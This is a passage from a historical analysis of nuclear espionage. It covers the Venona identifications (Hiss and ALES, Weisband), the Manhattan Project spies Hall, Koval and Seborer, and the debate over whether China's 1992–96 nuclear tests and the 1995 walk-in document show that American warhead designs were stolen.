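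Critics object that this reasoning is circular. The FBI already suspected Hiss because of Chambers, which gave it a reason to see him in the telegram. Later writers cited the telegram as proof that Chambers had told the truth. If Chambers's accusation helped lead the FBI to identify Hiss in the telegram, that identification doesn't independently support the accusation.

John Lowenthal, a lawyer who had volunteered for Hiss's defence as a student, went further and concluded, after comparing the telegram with undisputed facts about Hiss, that Hiss could not have been ALES. One difficulty with identifying Hiss as ALES is that ALES had worked for Soviet military intelligence continuously since 1935, whereas the case against Hiss concerned papers from 1938 and earlier.

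Official writers have also differed in how sure they are about identifications. The NSA's history identifies ALES as "probably Hiss", while Benson and Warner write that the FBI "determined" that he was. A notice at the front of Benson's internal history warns that a name in the traffic is not certain proof of secret work for the Soviets. The analysts made mistakes that they later had to correct. In one translation they identified BUMBLEBEE as David Greenglass, but somebody later crossed this out and wrote in Walter Lippmann, the newspaper columnist. Such errors were easy to make because the KGB sometimes gave two people the same cover name.

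Fuchs, Gold and Greenglass, who were at the centre of the atomic cases, all confessed. Their confessions are better evidence than bare admissions would be, because each gave investigators something to check. Fuchs picked out a photograph of Gold, whom Lamphere had been unable to find from the telegrams alone. Gold then confessed and helped lead the FBI to Greenglass.

This is good evidence that the method could work, but not that it worked every time. In the Fuchs case, investigators had a paper with a known author, a sister and a series of movements to check, but they had much less for many other sources. Most of the unidentified cover names in the KGB's New York telegrams appear three times or fewer. Hiss denied the charge until his death, so the case that he was ALES rests on how well the details of one telegram fit him.

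### How Moscow found out

The Soviets had a source in Arlington Hall's Russian section, William Weisband. He was a popular language adviser, the son of Russian parents, and could go anywhere in the section. He had reportedly worked for the KGB since 1934, and he joined the section in 1945. Gardner remembered Weisband watching him work out the list of atomic scientists in December 1946.

Kim Philby, Moscow's source inside MI6, arrived in Washington in the autumn of 1949 and regularly received summaries of the translations as part of his job. Notes from a KGB file suggest that he knew by late September that the Americans and British had identified CHARLES as Fuchs. According to Benson and Warner, Moscow began warning Fuchs's American contacts in October that they might have to escape through Mexico. Two of its couriers, Morris and Lona Cohen, got away. Gold, Greenglass and the Rosenbergs were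 still in the United States the next summer, and Fuchs was still at Harwell when the British came to question him.

Moscow could not do much more without exposing its own sources, because the Americans would have looked for a leak if every suspect had disappeared. The Soviets also could not retrieve the old telegrams. By the time Weisband could have told them that Gardner was reading KGB messages, they had already sent almost all the vulnerable ones, and the Americans had copies in Virginia.

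The Soviets could still protect their current messages. Coldspur dates a sweeping change of Soviet ciphers and radio procedures to 29 October 1948, nine days after Lamphere's first private meeting with Gardner. Benson attributes the Americans' loss of several recently broken Soviet military systems to probable espionage at Arlington Hall. The Americans kept finding names from the 1940s through Venona, but they lost much of their information about current Soviet military activity.

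The FBI found Weisband indirectly through Venona. It identified a source called NICK as Amadeo Sabatini, who pointed agents to an aircraft worker named Jones York. In April 1950 York told them that Weisband had been his handler in the early 1940s. The codebreaking agency suspended Weisband the next month. He denied spying, and the government never charged him with it, though he spent a year in prison for failing to appear before a grand jury. The NSA identifies him with ZVENO, a cover name in three of the telegrams, but Benson and Warner consider the evidence suggestive, not definite. According to the clearest of the three, ZVENO was taking an Italian course in Virginia and would soon leave for Britain, which fits Weisband's movements in the summer of 1943. The analysts did not finish translating that telegram until 1979, twelve years after Weisband died.

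## Theodore Hall, George Koval and Oscar Seborer: known to the public only decades later

Theodore Hall, George Koval and Oscar Seborer worked on the Manhattan Project while spying for the Soviet Union. The FBI had found out about all three by the mid-1950s, but the government never charged them and told the public nothing. Harvey Klehr and John Earl Haynes (2019) point out in *Project SOLO and the Seborers* that until 1995 the public knew of only two Soviet spies at Los Alamos, Klaus Fuchs and David Greenglass. By then the FBI had known of two more for about forty years.

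| | Work on the bomb | FBI learned of the spying | Public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | Los Alamos, from 1944 | 1949 or 1950 | 1995 |
| Koval | Oak Ridge and Dayton, 1944 to 1946 | 1954 or soon after | 2007 |
| Seborer | Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, until 1946 | 1955 | 2019 |

The government took about five years to detect Hall and about ten to detect Koval and Seborer. The public did not learn about them for another 45 to 64 years. The first delay occurred because investigators lacked evidence, but the second was largely deliberate, since a government may want to keep secret how it discovered a spy.

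### Hall: a name in a telegram but no witness

Hall was a Harvard physics student when the Manhattan Project hired him at 18. He reached Los Alamos in January 1944 and worked on the plutonium bomb. According to The Nation's *One Brother Gave the Soviets the A-Bomb. The Other Got a Medal*, he came to fear what would happen if the United States ended the war as the only country with such a weapon. That October he went to New York on leave for his nineteenth birthday. He and his former roommate, Saville Sax, looked for someone in Soviet intelligence, and each found a contact. Sax became Hall's courier.

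Like Hall, Fuchs passed the Soviets information about the plutonium bomb from Los Alamos, and neither man knew that the other was a spy. The Soviets could therefore check one account against the other.

The KGB's New York office used Hall's real name in a telegram about his recruitment. Once American codebreakers translated the telegram, the FBI could match him to the cover name MLAD, or "youngster", in other messages. Benson and Warner date the translation only to "sometime in 1949-50". The FBI was investigating Hall by April 1950, when he was a doctoral student in Chicago.

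In March 1951 FBI agents questioned Hall and Sax separately for three hours. Hall said he had never given secrets to anyone and nobody had ever asked him to. In February 1952 the FBI ended its constant monitoring of both men. Hall moved to Cambridge, England, in 1962 to work in biophysics. A year later an MI5 officer suggested that he ease his conscience by confessing, but Hall refused.

The government never prosecuted Hall. Benson and Warner think this was probably because it could not have made a case without revealing the codebreaking. The Nation finds this unconvincing. It quotes the historian Peter Kuznick, who noted that prosecutors had convicted Julius Rosenberg without revealing the telegrams. Kuznick suggested that they could have charged Hall with lying to the FBI, or indicted his wife to put pressure on him. Besides, the Soviets had already learned of the codebreaking from William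 Weisband, their source at Arlington Hall.

But Rosenberg's prosecutors had Greenglass and Harry Gold, who had both confessed and could testify. Prosecutors had no such witness against Hall. To convict him of lying about espionage, they would have had to prove the espionage. His wife, Joan, married him in 1947, after his wartime spying.

The magazine's explanation is that the Air Force protected Hall for the sake of his elder brother, Edward, an Air Force major who designed rocket engines and later led the development of the Minuteman missile. The FBI waited eleven weeks for permission to interview Edward, and the Air Force promoted him within two months of the interview. The timing fits this explanation, but the article cites no order or request to drop the case against Theodore. Prosecutors also did not charge Theodore after Edward retired from the Air Force in 1959, although Theodore lived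 in the United States for about three more years.

In February 1956 Alan Belmont, the FBI's third-ranking official, sent the bureau's leaders an analysis of whether they could use the telegrams in court, according to The Nation's *Cables Coming in From the Cold*. Roy Glauber, a fellow physicist at Los Alamos, could have been a witness against Hall, who had told him in 1944 about meeting a Soviet agent. But when FBI agents questioned Glauber in 1966, he protected his old friend and said he knew nothing.

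The public learned about Hall when the government began releasing the Venona translations. The first 49, all about atomic espionage, came out at a CIA ceremony on 11 July 1995, according to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *"On This Date in Cryptologic History" Calendar* (2024). Hall died in 1999.

### Koval: a Soviet officer in the American army

Koval was a trained GRU officer, unlike Hall, who had volunteered. A CIA-published review (2021) of Ann Hagedorn's biography *Sleeper Agent* outlines his career. He was born in Iowa in 1913 and moved to the Soviet Union with his parents in 1932. He earned a degree in Moscow, became a Soviet citizen and joined the GRU, which sent him back to America in 1940. He lived there under his real name but did not mention his years in the Soviet Union.

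The US Army drafted Koval in 1943, noticed his technical ability and in August 1944 posted him to Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the Manhattan Project enriched uranium. He measured radiation and kept workers safe from it, so he had a top-secret clearance and drove an army jeep all over the site. Arnold Kramish, who also worked at Oak Ridge, says in Smithsonian Magazine's *George Koval* that few other people "had access to the entire program". In June 1945 Koval moved to a plant in Dayton, Ohio, that made polonium, a radioactive element used in the bomb's trigger.

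Some writers have suspected that the GRU arranged Koval's posting to Oak Ridge. Hagedorn thinks it far more likely that the army made a sensible decision about a capable recruit after only a cursory look at his background.

Koval left the army in February 1946. The company that ran the Dayton plant offered him a job, but he turned it down, probably because the new security check would have exposed his lies. Igor Gouzenko's defection had also made America more dangerous for GRU officers. Koval left for Moscow in October 1948.

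The FBI began looking for George Koval in 1954, while investigating someone else, and uncovered his past. By then he had been out of the United States for about six years. According to HistoryNet, agents interviewed his former colleagues and swore them to secrecy, so a number of American scientists knew about Koval for half a century and kept quiet.

In 1999 Koval, retired and short of money, went to the American embassy in Moscow to ask whether he qualified for veteran's benefits. He did not qualify. The reviewer thinks the GRU feared the embarrassment of one of its wartime officers asking the Americans for money. It raised his pension, gave him awards and wrote an official history of his case. A 2002 Russian book, *The GRU and the Atomic Bomb*, described his work but used only his cover name, Delmar.

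Koval died in January 2006. On 2 November 2007 President Vladimir Putin made him a Hero of the Russian Federation and publicly named him as Delmar. Smithsonian Magazine reports that Putin may have first heard of Koval only the year before, when he saw a portrait at a GRU museum and asked who it was.

What Koval could have seen is much clearer than what he sent. Hagedorn, using GRU documents and histories, credits him with describing the layout of the plants and the methods for producing plutonium and polonium. But HistoryNet reported that nobody had located his reports, which ran to an estimated hundred pages. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, found no sign of them in seven volumes of documents from the Soviet project. The GRU also had a reason to overstate Koval's contribution, because it was now celebrating him.

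### Seborer: a name overheard in Toronto

Seborer was an army technician who had studied electrical engineering. He worked at Oak Ridge, moved to Los Alamos in 1944 and stayed until 1946. At the first nuclear test, in July 1945, his unit measured the shock through the ground. He later joined a Navy laboratory in Connecticut that worked on sonar.

In August 1949 Seborer's Navy commanding officer recommended removing him as a security risk over concerns that he associated with communists, but a review board overturned the decision three weeks later. When he resigned from his next Navy job in June 1951, nobody had connected him with espionage. A month later he sailed for Europe with his brother Stuart, Stuart's wife, Miriam, and her mother. In 1952 all four disappeared into East Germany.

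The FBI learned about Seborer through SOLO, an operation that used two American communists, Jack and Morris Childs, as informants inside their party's leadership. In November 1954 Jack Childs went to Toronto with Isidore Needleman, a New York lawyer who had worked for Amtorg, the Soviet trading company in America. There Childs heard a Canadian party official ask Needleman how to spell "Seborer".

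Childs spent the next year getting the story from Needleman, who wanted news from Moscow about the family. Childs kept saying that he needed to know more before he could help. In September 1955 Needleman told him that Oscar had been in New Mexico and added, "I won't draw you a diagram". An FBI microphone in Needleman's office confirmed Childs's account of the conversation. That November Needleman wrote down the four names, noted beside Oscar's that he had handed over "the formula for the 'A' bomb", and burned the paper.

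FBI officials first worried that they had missed a major case. An internal memorandum reassured them that the earlier loyalty investigations had found no hint of espionage, so the bureau was "not vulnerable" to blame for the delay.

The FBI needed a cover for asking about the Seborers, because Needleman might hear about the questions and suspect Childs. Miriam's cousin, Rose Mendelsohn, had written to the State Department in 1952, worried about the missing travellers. The FBI persuaded her to write to Oscar's brother Max as well, and agents used her concern to explain their interviews. Needleman heard about the inquiries but apparently accepted the explanation.

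Miriam returned to America in December 1969, after a divorce. When the FBI interviewed her in 1970, she denied any knowledge of spying. Agents could not confront her with what they knew, because SOLO was still running and they had no independent evidence.

The FBI released the crucial papers in 2011, but Seborer's story was in a few dozen pages scattered among tens of thousands. Klehr and Haynes found it and published it in 2019, four years after Seborer died in Moscow in April 2015. There had been a clue in print since 1974, when a New York publisher released a book by Stuart under the name Stewart Smith. The English edition gave Stuart's real surname, and in it he thanked both Oscar and Needleman. These details would have meant little to a reader who didn't already know what Needleman had told Childs.

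The importance of what Seborer passed on is uncertain. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The fourth atomic spy* (2021) cites laboratory documents in rejecting the suggestion that he was the most damaging of the four spies there. Klehr and Haynes admit knowing only that he provided something. They infer that it was somewhat important because the Soviet Union gave him the Order of the Red Star in 1964, but their source for the medal is a post on a Russian blogging site.

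### Copies of closed files

In June 1950 the Americans still knew many of the KGB's wartime sources only by cover name. According to Benson, the FBI's Robert Lamphere that month listed 64 cover names from the telegrams that he and his colleagues had identified, at least tentatively, and 206 that they had not. The KGB's files could show who many of these sources were, but the Russian services have kept most of the files closed, so historians depend heavily on what two men copied from them.

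Vasili Mitrokhin, an archivist in the KGB's foreign intelligence service, secretly made notes on its files from 1972 while he supervised their move to a new headquarters. He hid the notes at home and brought them to Britain in 1992. In the 1990s, Russia's foreign intelligence service let Alexander Vassiliev, a former KGB officer who had become a journalist, read old KGB files for a book he was writing with an American historian. Vassiliev's notebooks, more than a thousand pages of extracts and summaries, became public in 2009.

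The copyist who made such notes might have misread a file, left out something important or invented a passage. Vassiliev's hosts could also choose which files to show him. Even an accurate copy could repeat a KGB officer's boast to his superiors. Historians cannot check the notes against the originals, so they look for agreement with records the copyist had no chance to see.

In the Seborer case, Vassiliev had copied a 1947 message in which Moscow told its officers in America to get back in touch with a group of sources. Three of them were brothers, with the cover names Relative, Godfather and Godsend. A fourth, Nata, was probably a woman. Someone at Amtorg, called Intermediary, had organised the group. Godsend had been at Los Alamos and had supplied information on the bomb. Moscow thought he was now at a university and wanted to know whether he could go back to the laboratory.

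Nobody could identify Godsend from this alone, because thousands of young men had left the Manhattan Project for college. The FBI files, released two years after the notebooks, described a family that matched. Needleman had worked at Amtorg and had told Childs, the FBI's informant, that he was the intermediary between the brothers and a Russian. Oscar had applied for a civilian job at Los Alamos in May 1947, withdrawn a month later and started at the University of Michigan that September. Vassiliev could hardly have tailored his notes to match secret FBI papers, and Childs's reports dated from the 1950s, long before Vassiliev took his notes.

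The match is strong for Oscar but weaker for his relatives. There were four Seborer brothers, so identifying Max and Stuart as Relative and Godfather is partly a guess. Moscow's message also described the group as having "hardly been used for work", which does not sound like the source of the bomb's formula. Klehr and Haynes suggest that Oscar had given his best material to the GRU before the KGB took over the group in 1945. One piece of evidence is the notes on Oak Ridge experiments that FBI agents found when they secretly searched a GRU officer's New York flat in 1944. Oscar had worked at Oak Ridge, but so had Koval. Alternatively, Needleman may have exaggerated.

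Mitrokhin's notes exposed another atomic source, Melita Norwood, who had been a secretary at a British metals research association that did work for the bomb project. MI5 learned of her role in 1992. The public found out in 1999, when Mitrokhin and the historian Christopher Andrew published a book based on the notes. Norwood was 87, and the British authorities did not prosecute her.

### The spy called Perseus

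In the early 1990s, retired KGB officers published memoirs describing an important spy at Los Alamos called Perseus, whom nobody had identified. Klehr and Haynes argue that Soviet and then Russian intelligence invented him to protect Hall, who was still alive and had not been publicly exposed. In the memoirs, Perseus later took the cover name Mlad, which was really Hall's, but his other characteristics did not fit Hall.

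In 1996, Benson and Warner had proposed a more innocent origin for the name Perseus. The telegrams did not contain that name, but they mentioned a source called PERS, previously FOGEL. Benson and Warner thought the Russian writers had changed PERS to Perseus, arbitrarily or by mistake. Both explanations could be partly right. A real cover name may have suggested the false one, but a mistake over a name would not explain why the memoirs gave Mlad someone else's characteristics.

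Benson and Warner also listed PERS as apparently one of four Soviet sources at Los Alamos, with Fuchs, Greenglass and Hall. Haynes and Klehr, writing with Vassiliev in *Spies* (2009), used his notebooks to identify PERS as Russell McNutt, an engineer with a company that was designing part of the Oak Ridge plant. Los Alamos did have at least four spies, but the fourth was Seborer, whose group does not appear in the decrypted telegrams. The NSA's published history of Venona, reprinted in 2019, still describes PERS as unidentified.

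### Who was kept in the dark

The secrecy around these cases also kept information from parts of the American government. When FBI director J. Edgar Hoover warned the Air Force about Hall in January 1951, he attributed the information only to "a highly confidential source of known reliability". Benson and Warner found no definite evidence that anyone had told President Truman about Venona, and he continued to insist that wartime espionage had been insignificant. Even experienced intelligence officers without access to the telegrams dismissed the spy cases as hysteria, and Benson and Warner think this may have led some of them to underestimate Soviet espionage.

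Moscow had known about the codebreaking since the 1940s, so keeping Hall's telegram secret mainly hid it from Americans. Benson and Warner nevertheless think the secrecy made some sense during the Korean War, when officials did not want to give up any advantage in codebreaking.

The FBI had a better reason to keep silent about Seborer, because Needleman apparently never realised that Childs was an informant and kept confiding in him. In September 1963, after returning from a month in a Soviet sanatorium, Needleman told Childs that he had seen both brothers in Moscow and that Oscar had been the "main man in the operation".

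## China's nuclear tests: inferring theft from a rival's progress

The American analysts who began to suspect Chinese espionage in the early 1990s had only a series of nuclear tests as evidence, whereas Gouzenko's papers, the Venona telegrams and the KGB's files had all mentioned spies, if only by cover name. The analysts were probably right that China was testing small, light warheads, but they had much less reason to conclude that it had used American secrets.

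### What a test reveals from outside

An underground explosion sends waves through the rock, and seismometers thousands of kilometres away can record them. Seismologists work out the location from the times at which the waves reach different stations. From the strength of the waves they estimate the yield, which is the energy released, measured by the weight of TNT that would release as much. A kiloton is the equivalent of 1,000 tons of TNT. One formula that seismologists have used for explosions in hard rock is:

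magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

Suppose the magnitude is 5.0. Subtracting 4.45 leaves 0.55, and dividing that by 0.75 gives 0.73. Ten to the power of 0.73 is about 5.4, so the yield was about 5 kilotons. But a true magnitude of 4.8 would mean a yield of about 3 kilotons, and 5.2 would mean 10 kilotons. The 4.45 in the formula also depends on the rock under the test site, so analysts who have never recorded an explosion of known size there can easily be wrong by this much.

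A government can also muffle a test by setting off the device in a large underground cavity. In February 2026 American officials accused China of carrying out a secret test on 22 June 2020, with a magnitude of 2.75. They estimated the yield at about 10 tons if the explosion was not muffled (the formula above gives about 5). Schneider (2026), an advocate of renewed American testing, calculates in the commentary *Covert Nuclear Testing and the Enormous Increase in Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capability* that the yield could have been more than 400 tons if it was muffled.

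Airborne debris can show what a bomb was made of, which seismic waves cannot. American analysts had predicted for years that China's first bomb would use plutonium. *The Chinese Nuclear Weapons Program* (Burr, 2000), a collection of declassified documents, describes their surprise when fallout from the October 1964 test showed that the bomb had used uranium, in a more sophisticated design than that of the Hiroshima bomb. But China held all its tests after 1980 underground, where the rock traps most of the debris, so by the 1990s analysts had lost much of their best evidence about what was inside a Chinese bomb.

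Satellites can photograph the tunnels and shafts at a test site, but people occasionally reveal what instruments can't, such as the purpose of a weapon. In 1980 General Zhang Aiping, who ran China's strategic weapons programmes, told a visiting physicist from Los Alamos that China needed a neutron bomb, according to *Red China's "Capitalist Bomb"* (Ray, 2015), a study published by the American defence department's National Defense University. A neutron bomb is a small nuclear weapon that releases more of its energy as radiation and less as blast.

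None of these methods measures the weight of the device. A warhead that fits on a slim missile and an apparatus too heavy to fly could have the same yield and produce seismic waves that look the same. The methods also cannot show where the designers got their ideas.

### The Soviet test of 1949

The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb in Kazakhstan on 29 August 1949 and did not announce it. Five days later, an American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska collected radioactive dust. Chemists found that the dust came from a recent atomic explosion and that the bomb had used plutonium. President Truman announced the Soviet test on 23 September. The CIA had thought the Soviet Union would most likely get its first bomb in 1953.

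The Soviet bomb was a close copy of the American plutonium bomb, which Fuchs and Hall had described to Moscow. Analysts could not detect the copying from the dust, because a plutonium bomb that Soviet physicists had designed on their own would have left much the same traces. The Venona telegrams exposed Fuchs at about the same time, independently of the test.

China's 1964 bomb also surprised American analysts, which Burr attributes to the skill of Chinese scientists. A rival's unexpected progress may indicate theft, as it did in 1949, or only that forecasters had underestimated the rival.

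### The tests of 1992 to 1996

China resumed testing in May 1992 after a gap of almost two years, and continued until July 1996. For most of that time no other country was testing. Wisconsin Project's *China's Nuclear Update* (1999) gives these estimates for the first five tests:

| Date | Estimated yield in kilotons |
|---|---|
| 21 May 1992 | 660 to 1,000 |
| 25 September 1992 | 1 to 20 |
| 5 October 1993 | 40 to 80 |
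| 10 June 1994 | 10 to 100 |
| 7 October 1994 | 40 to 150 |

Outsiders were not sure how many nuclear tests China had conducted since 1964. IRIS, a group of American seismology institutions, described China's last test as at least its 44th, while a list the CIA compiled from open sources had 45.

According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The China Problem* (1999), American intelligence agencies became concerned in 1992 that China was working on thermonuclear warheads with a better yield-to-weight ratio, meaning more explosive force per kilogram. Lighter warheads let a missile fly farther or carry several at once, and they make it easier to build missiles small enough to move by road or launch from a submarine. American officials did not believe that Chinese science was advanced enough to produce such warheads alone, so they suspected that China had stolen American secrets.

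The tests started a debate inside the U.S. government. The Energy Department came to believe that Chinese espionage had succeeded. According to press reports cited by the Congressional Research Service, a White House official asked the CIA in August 1997 for an alternative assessment.

### Tiger Trap and the neutron bomb

The suspicion was easier to believe because American officials thought China had stolen a warhead design before. *Cox Report Overview*, the Cox committee's summary published in Arms Control Today, states that China stole design information on the W70 warhead from Lawrence Livermore in the late 1970s. The W70 armed the Lance, an American short-range missile, and one version was a neutron bomb.

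The FBI's investigation, code-named Tiger Trap, centred on a Livermore scientist, whom newspapers identified in 2000 as Gwo-Bao Min. He lost his job after a two-year investigation, but prosecutors never charged him because they did not have enough evidence. The public first heard of the case in 1990. China may have learned of it that year, allegedly from Katrina Leung, an FBI informant in Los Angeles. Prosecutors never charged her with espionage.

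According to the Cox committee, the government learned of the W70 theft several months after it happened, which would be unusually quick. The start date of the FBI's investigation is less clear. The Congressional Research Service suggests that it began "perhaps in 1986", but also implies that it was already under way in 1982.

Whichever date is right, the FBI was already investigating when China tested a neutron bomb on 29 September 1988, so the test did not expose the theft. It showed that China could build the kind of weapon whose design it was suspected of stealing.

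Chinese interest in the neutron bomb began in public. In June 1977 the *Washington Post* revealed American plans to produce neutron bombs, and the Soviet Union protested loudly. That September General Zhang published a poem in the *People's Daily* declaring that neutron bombs "are not difficult". According to Ray, Chinese scientists began their research the same year. They conducted five related tests between 1982 and 1984, paused for 30 months, and tested a finished design in 1988. Deng Xiaoping and other leaders decided not to deploy it. *The Bomb is Back* (Zhao, 2026), a review of recent books on the Chinese programme, explains that they thought such a weapon too easy to use for a country that wanted its arsenal only to deter attack.

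The best-known reply to the Cox committee, *The Cox Committee Report* (Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues, 1999), came from Stanford University that December. The physicist W. K. H. Panofsky, who had advised several presidents on nuclear weapons, wrote its chapter on warheads. He argued that the W70 theft hardly mattered, because China had never deployed a neutron bomb and the weapon had little military use. He also corrected the committee's claim that no country had ever deployed a neutron bomb, since the United States had done so, with the Lance among other systems.

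Ray's history weakens Panofsky's first point. Chinese scientists were short of money and worried that the neutron bomb would distract them from making their other warheads smaller, so they combined the two projects and worked on the problems both shared. Chinese accounts describe a test in December 1984 as the breakthrough for both. If stolen W70 information helped with the neutron bomb, it may also have helped with the small warheads of the 1990s. Ray does not claim this happened, and his Chinese sources do not mention any foreign designs.

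In early 1996 a spy told American intelligence that China had tried in 1995 to get more information about the neutron bomb. Some people guessed from this that the 1988 test had failed, though the Chinese scientists in Ray's account remembered it as a success. The Cox committee said that China had stolen neutron bomb information from an American weapons laboratory and that the government had learned of it in 1996. The Congressional Research Service reports that the government had no evidence that any laboratory was involved in the 1995 attempt.

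### The argument from the tests

The inference from the tests to theft depends on three premises:

1. From 1992 to 1996 China was testing small, light thermonuclear warheads.
2. Its scientists could not have developed them by then through their own work.
3. Published information, or simply knowing that such warheads existed, could not have made up the difference.

If all three are true, somebody must have given China secret information. But it might not have come from a particular American laboratory, or even from the United States. Some people at the time speculated that Russia or France had given China test data.

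How strongly the tests suggest theft depends mostly on how likely they were without it. In an invented example, an analyst starts out considering theft and no theft equally likely, and thinks that with stolen secrets China would have had a 90 per cent chance of testing small warheads by 1996. If the chance without stolen secrets was only 5 per cent, the tests should raise the analyst's estimate of the probability of theft from 50 to about 95 per cent. If the chance was 60 per cent, the estimate should rise only to 60 per cent. The Cox committee's view was close to the 5 per cent case. It wrote that without stolen secrets it would have been "virtually impossible" for China to test small warheads successfully before 1996.

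### Were the warheads small?

The evidence for the first premise was indirect but good. *Chinese Nuclear Testing and Warhead Development* (Medalia 1997), a report for Congress written before the spy scandal became public, made the case from open sources. China had mostly stopped testing its largest bombs after 1976. It was also developing new missiles that needed light warheads, including the mobile DF-31, which could reportedly carry only 700 kilograms.

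Medalia also looked at where the tests took place. Seismic and satellite data showed two testing areas at Lop Nor, the Chinese test site. The Chinese apparently used horizontal tunnels in the mountains to the west, and they used vertical shafts on the flatter ground to the east. The Americans had used tunnels almost entirely to test how explosions affected military equipment, because a tunnel has room for instruments and samples. They developed warheads in shafts, which were much quicker to dig. Seven of the nine Chinese tests in the 1990s were in the eastern area, so Medalia concluded that China was very probably developing warheads.

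Medalia thought that China was following the same technical path as the other nuclear powers, all of which had started with large bombs and moved to lighter ones. China could therefore be expected to work on small warheads next, with or without American secrets.

New Chinese-language material has since supported the first premise. Zhang (2025) used this material in *Development of China's Nuclear Warhead Miniaturization and Its Strategic Implications* and found that China could make smaller and lighter warheads than outsiders had generally thought.

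### Could China have developed them alone?

The dispute is mainly about the second premise. The Cox committee argued that China had "leaped, in a handful of years" from designs of the 1950s to modern ones. It judged China's starting point by the warheads on the country's long-range missiles, which were indeed old and heavy. But Chinese scientists had been working on better designs that China had not deployed, so those warheads were a poor guide to what the scientists knew.

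Ray's account, drawn from memoirs and biographies, traces the leap to about twenty years of work. Yu Min, who led the theoretical work on new warheads, had been trying to shrink the primary, or first stage, since the early 1970s. By 1976 he and his colleagues were struggling. They made progress in the tests of 1982 to 1984, and in 1986 they warned China's leaders that a test ban might come before they had finished. The leaders gave them more money. In 1989 a small group drew up plans for a new warhead, and the tests of the 1990s followed.

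The American scientist Danny Stillman, who had worked at Los Alamos and met Chinese weapons scientists in the 1990s, heard a similar story. They told him that they had started on small warheads in the 1970s but, for lack of supercomputers, had not succeeded until a test on 25 September 1992. That test was one of the hardest for outsiders to interpret, and the Wisconsin Project's list gives its estimated yield as anywhere from 1 to 20 kilotons.

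Chinese scientists who had used stolen designs would have been unlikely to tell Stillman. Ray gives a similar warning about the memoirs, which all stress self-reliance and began to appear in 2000, soon after the Cox committee's accusations. Stillman's book was slow to be published. The CIA objected to about 15 per cent of the manuscript on the grounds that it was classified, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *China's Nuclear Weapons* (2008).

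In a 1994 book that Medalia cites, the historians John Lewis and Xue Litai wrote that China's guidelines in the 1970s already called for small warheads. The book came out before the accusations of theft, when Chinese sources had less reason to emphasize a long independent effort.

China had also progressed quickly before. It tested its first atomic bomb in October 1964 and a large thermonuclear one in June 1967, 32 months later. The same step took the United States more than seven years. A history of the Chinese hydrogen bomb in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) concluded that China built it without foreign help, but *The Chinese nuclear tests, 1964–1996* (Reed, 2008) listed "intelligence gathering" alongside hard work and technical skill among the reasons for China's rapid progress.

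All this makes "virtually impossible" much too strong a claim. But it does not show that China used no stolen secrets, because China had plenty of time to use them in a programme that lasted twenty years. Chinese scientists may have done most of the work themselves and still saved several years with a few stolen facts.

### Published facts and useful hints

China's government maintained that the sizes, weights and shapes of the American warheads were no secret. Much of this information was in print, and Panofsky mentioned the reference books of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, as an open source. Gordon Prather, a nuclear physicist who reviewed the Cox committee's findings in 1999, blamed Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary's openness policy for releasing so much that China had no need to spy. But O'Leary took office in 1993, so her policy cannot explain the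 test of September 1992.

China could also have learned from the mere existence of the American warheads. The encyclopedia article *Cox Report* quotes Hu Side, a director of China's nuclear weapons academy, as saying that all the United States had done for China was prove that such weapons worked. Scientists who know that a small warhead is possible can keep going after failures that might otherwise make them stop.

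Hints about how to make one would have been more useful, especially to China, which held only about 45 tests, against 1,030 by the United States, and had little room for mistakes. For this reason, Yu Min told his colleagues to choose their technical path carefully. The American intelligence agencies concluded in April 1999 that espionage had helped China avoid less promising approaches. Panofsky thought it most unlikely that any country would copy a warhead from partial information without drawings, but he found it plausible that China could have used similar basic ideas to improve its own designs. He and the agencies therefore disagreed less about how stolen information might have helped than about how much of it China had and whether it mattered.

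### What the critics got right

Panofsky's best evidence against copying was the Chinese device itself. He wrote that it was believed to be larger than the W88 and "not even remotely a copy". He also pointed out that the Cox committee had not traced any Chinese weapon to an American source. The committee's strongest evidence was a Chinese document that a stranger had given the CIA in 1995. The document might show that China had American secrets, but not that it had built anything from them.

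Panofsky's argument about testing was weaker. China had stopped testing in 1996, and he thought it could hardly deploy a new generation of warheads without further tests, so he considered it extremely unlikely that the DF-31 would carry a new, untested warhead. But the committee claimed that China had already tested its new warheads between 1992 and 1996, and later research supports this. Nicholas Rostow, the committee's former deputy staff director, replied to the Stanford critics that the committee's important findings rested almost entirely on classified information. Neither the critics nor the public could check this.

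In November 2025, Hui Zhang, a Chinese-born physicist at Harvard, published the fullest history of the programme. *The Untold Story of China's Nuclear Weapon Development and Testing* lists 46 tests from 1964 to 1996 and gives the purpose of each. According to Schneider, Zhang describes a DF-31 warhead tested in 1992 as similar to the W88 and about 80 per cent as efficient, but largely denies that China gained much from espionage.

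Schneider thinks the similarity suggests that the Chinese warhead may be a version of the American one, adapted to Chinese needs. But designers fitting a powerful warhead into a narrow missile face the same physics in both countries, and may arrive at similar designs independently. The book's Chinese sources are much better evidence of when China tested each design than of where the ideas came from, because an author in China who knew of stolen secrets would have had good reason to leave them out.

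## The document a stranger gave the CIA in 1995

In 1995 a Chinese national approached the CIA outside China, uninvited, and offered secret Chinese military papers. One of them contained information about the W88 and several other American warheads. Until then, American analysts had suspected theft mainly because of China's nuclear tests. Now they could compare the document with their own secret files, and they concluded that it contained American design information.

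### Thirteen thousand pages

Senior intelligence officials told The Washington Post in 2000 that the walk-in was a missile specialist who provided about 13,000 pages over several months. The encyclopedia article *Cox Report* places the approach at the American Institute in Taiwan, which functions as an embassy. The Congressional Research Service cites a statement by Christopher Cox that the walk-in also offered material to Taiwan.

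The passage on the W88 was among the first that American linguists translated. *China Spy Probe Shifts to Missiles* (Pincus and Loeb, 2000) reported that they did not finish the rest for four years, a delay that a senior law enforcement official called a major blunder. After reviewing the full set in 2000, intelligence agencies concluded that Chinese spies had collected more American missile technology than nuclear secrets. About four years of the delay in detecting the missile losses therefore came after the CIA had received the evidence.

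The paper that caused the alarm was 74 pages long and dated 1988. Arlen Specter, a senator investigating how the government had handled the case, gave one of the fuller public descriptions in *Report on the Investigation of Espionage Allegations Against Dr. Wen Ho Lee* (2000). He wrote that the paper was said to be a plan for modernising China's nuclear forces. It was intended for the First Ministry of Machine Building, which was responsible for missiles and their nose cones. The paper contained dozens of facts about American warheads, mostly in a two-page chart of Air Force and Navy weapons that included some older bombs, the W80 cruise missile warhead, the W87 and the W88. The Chinese planners treated the American warheads as the state of the art, against which China should measure its own.

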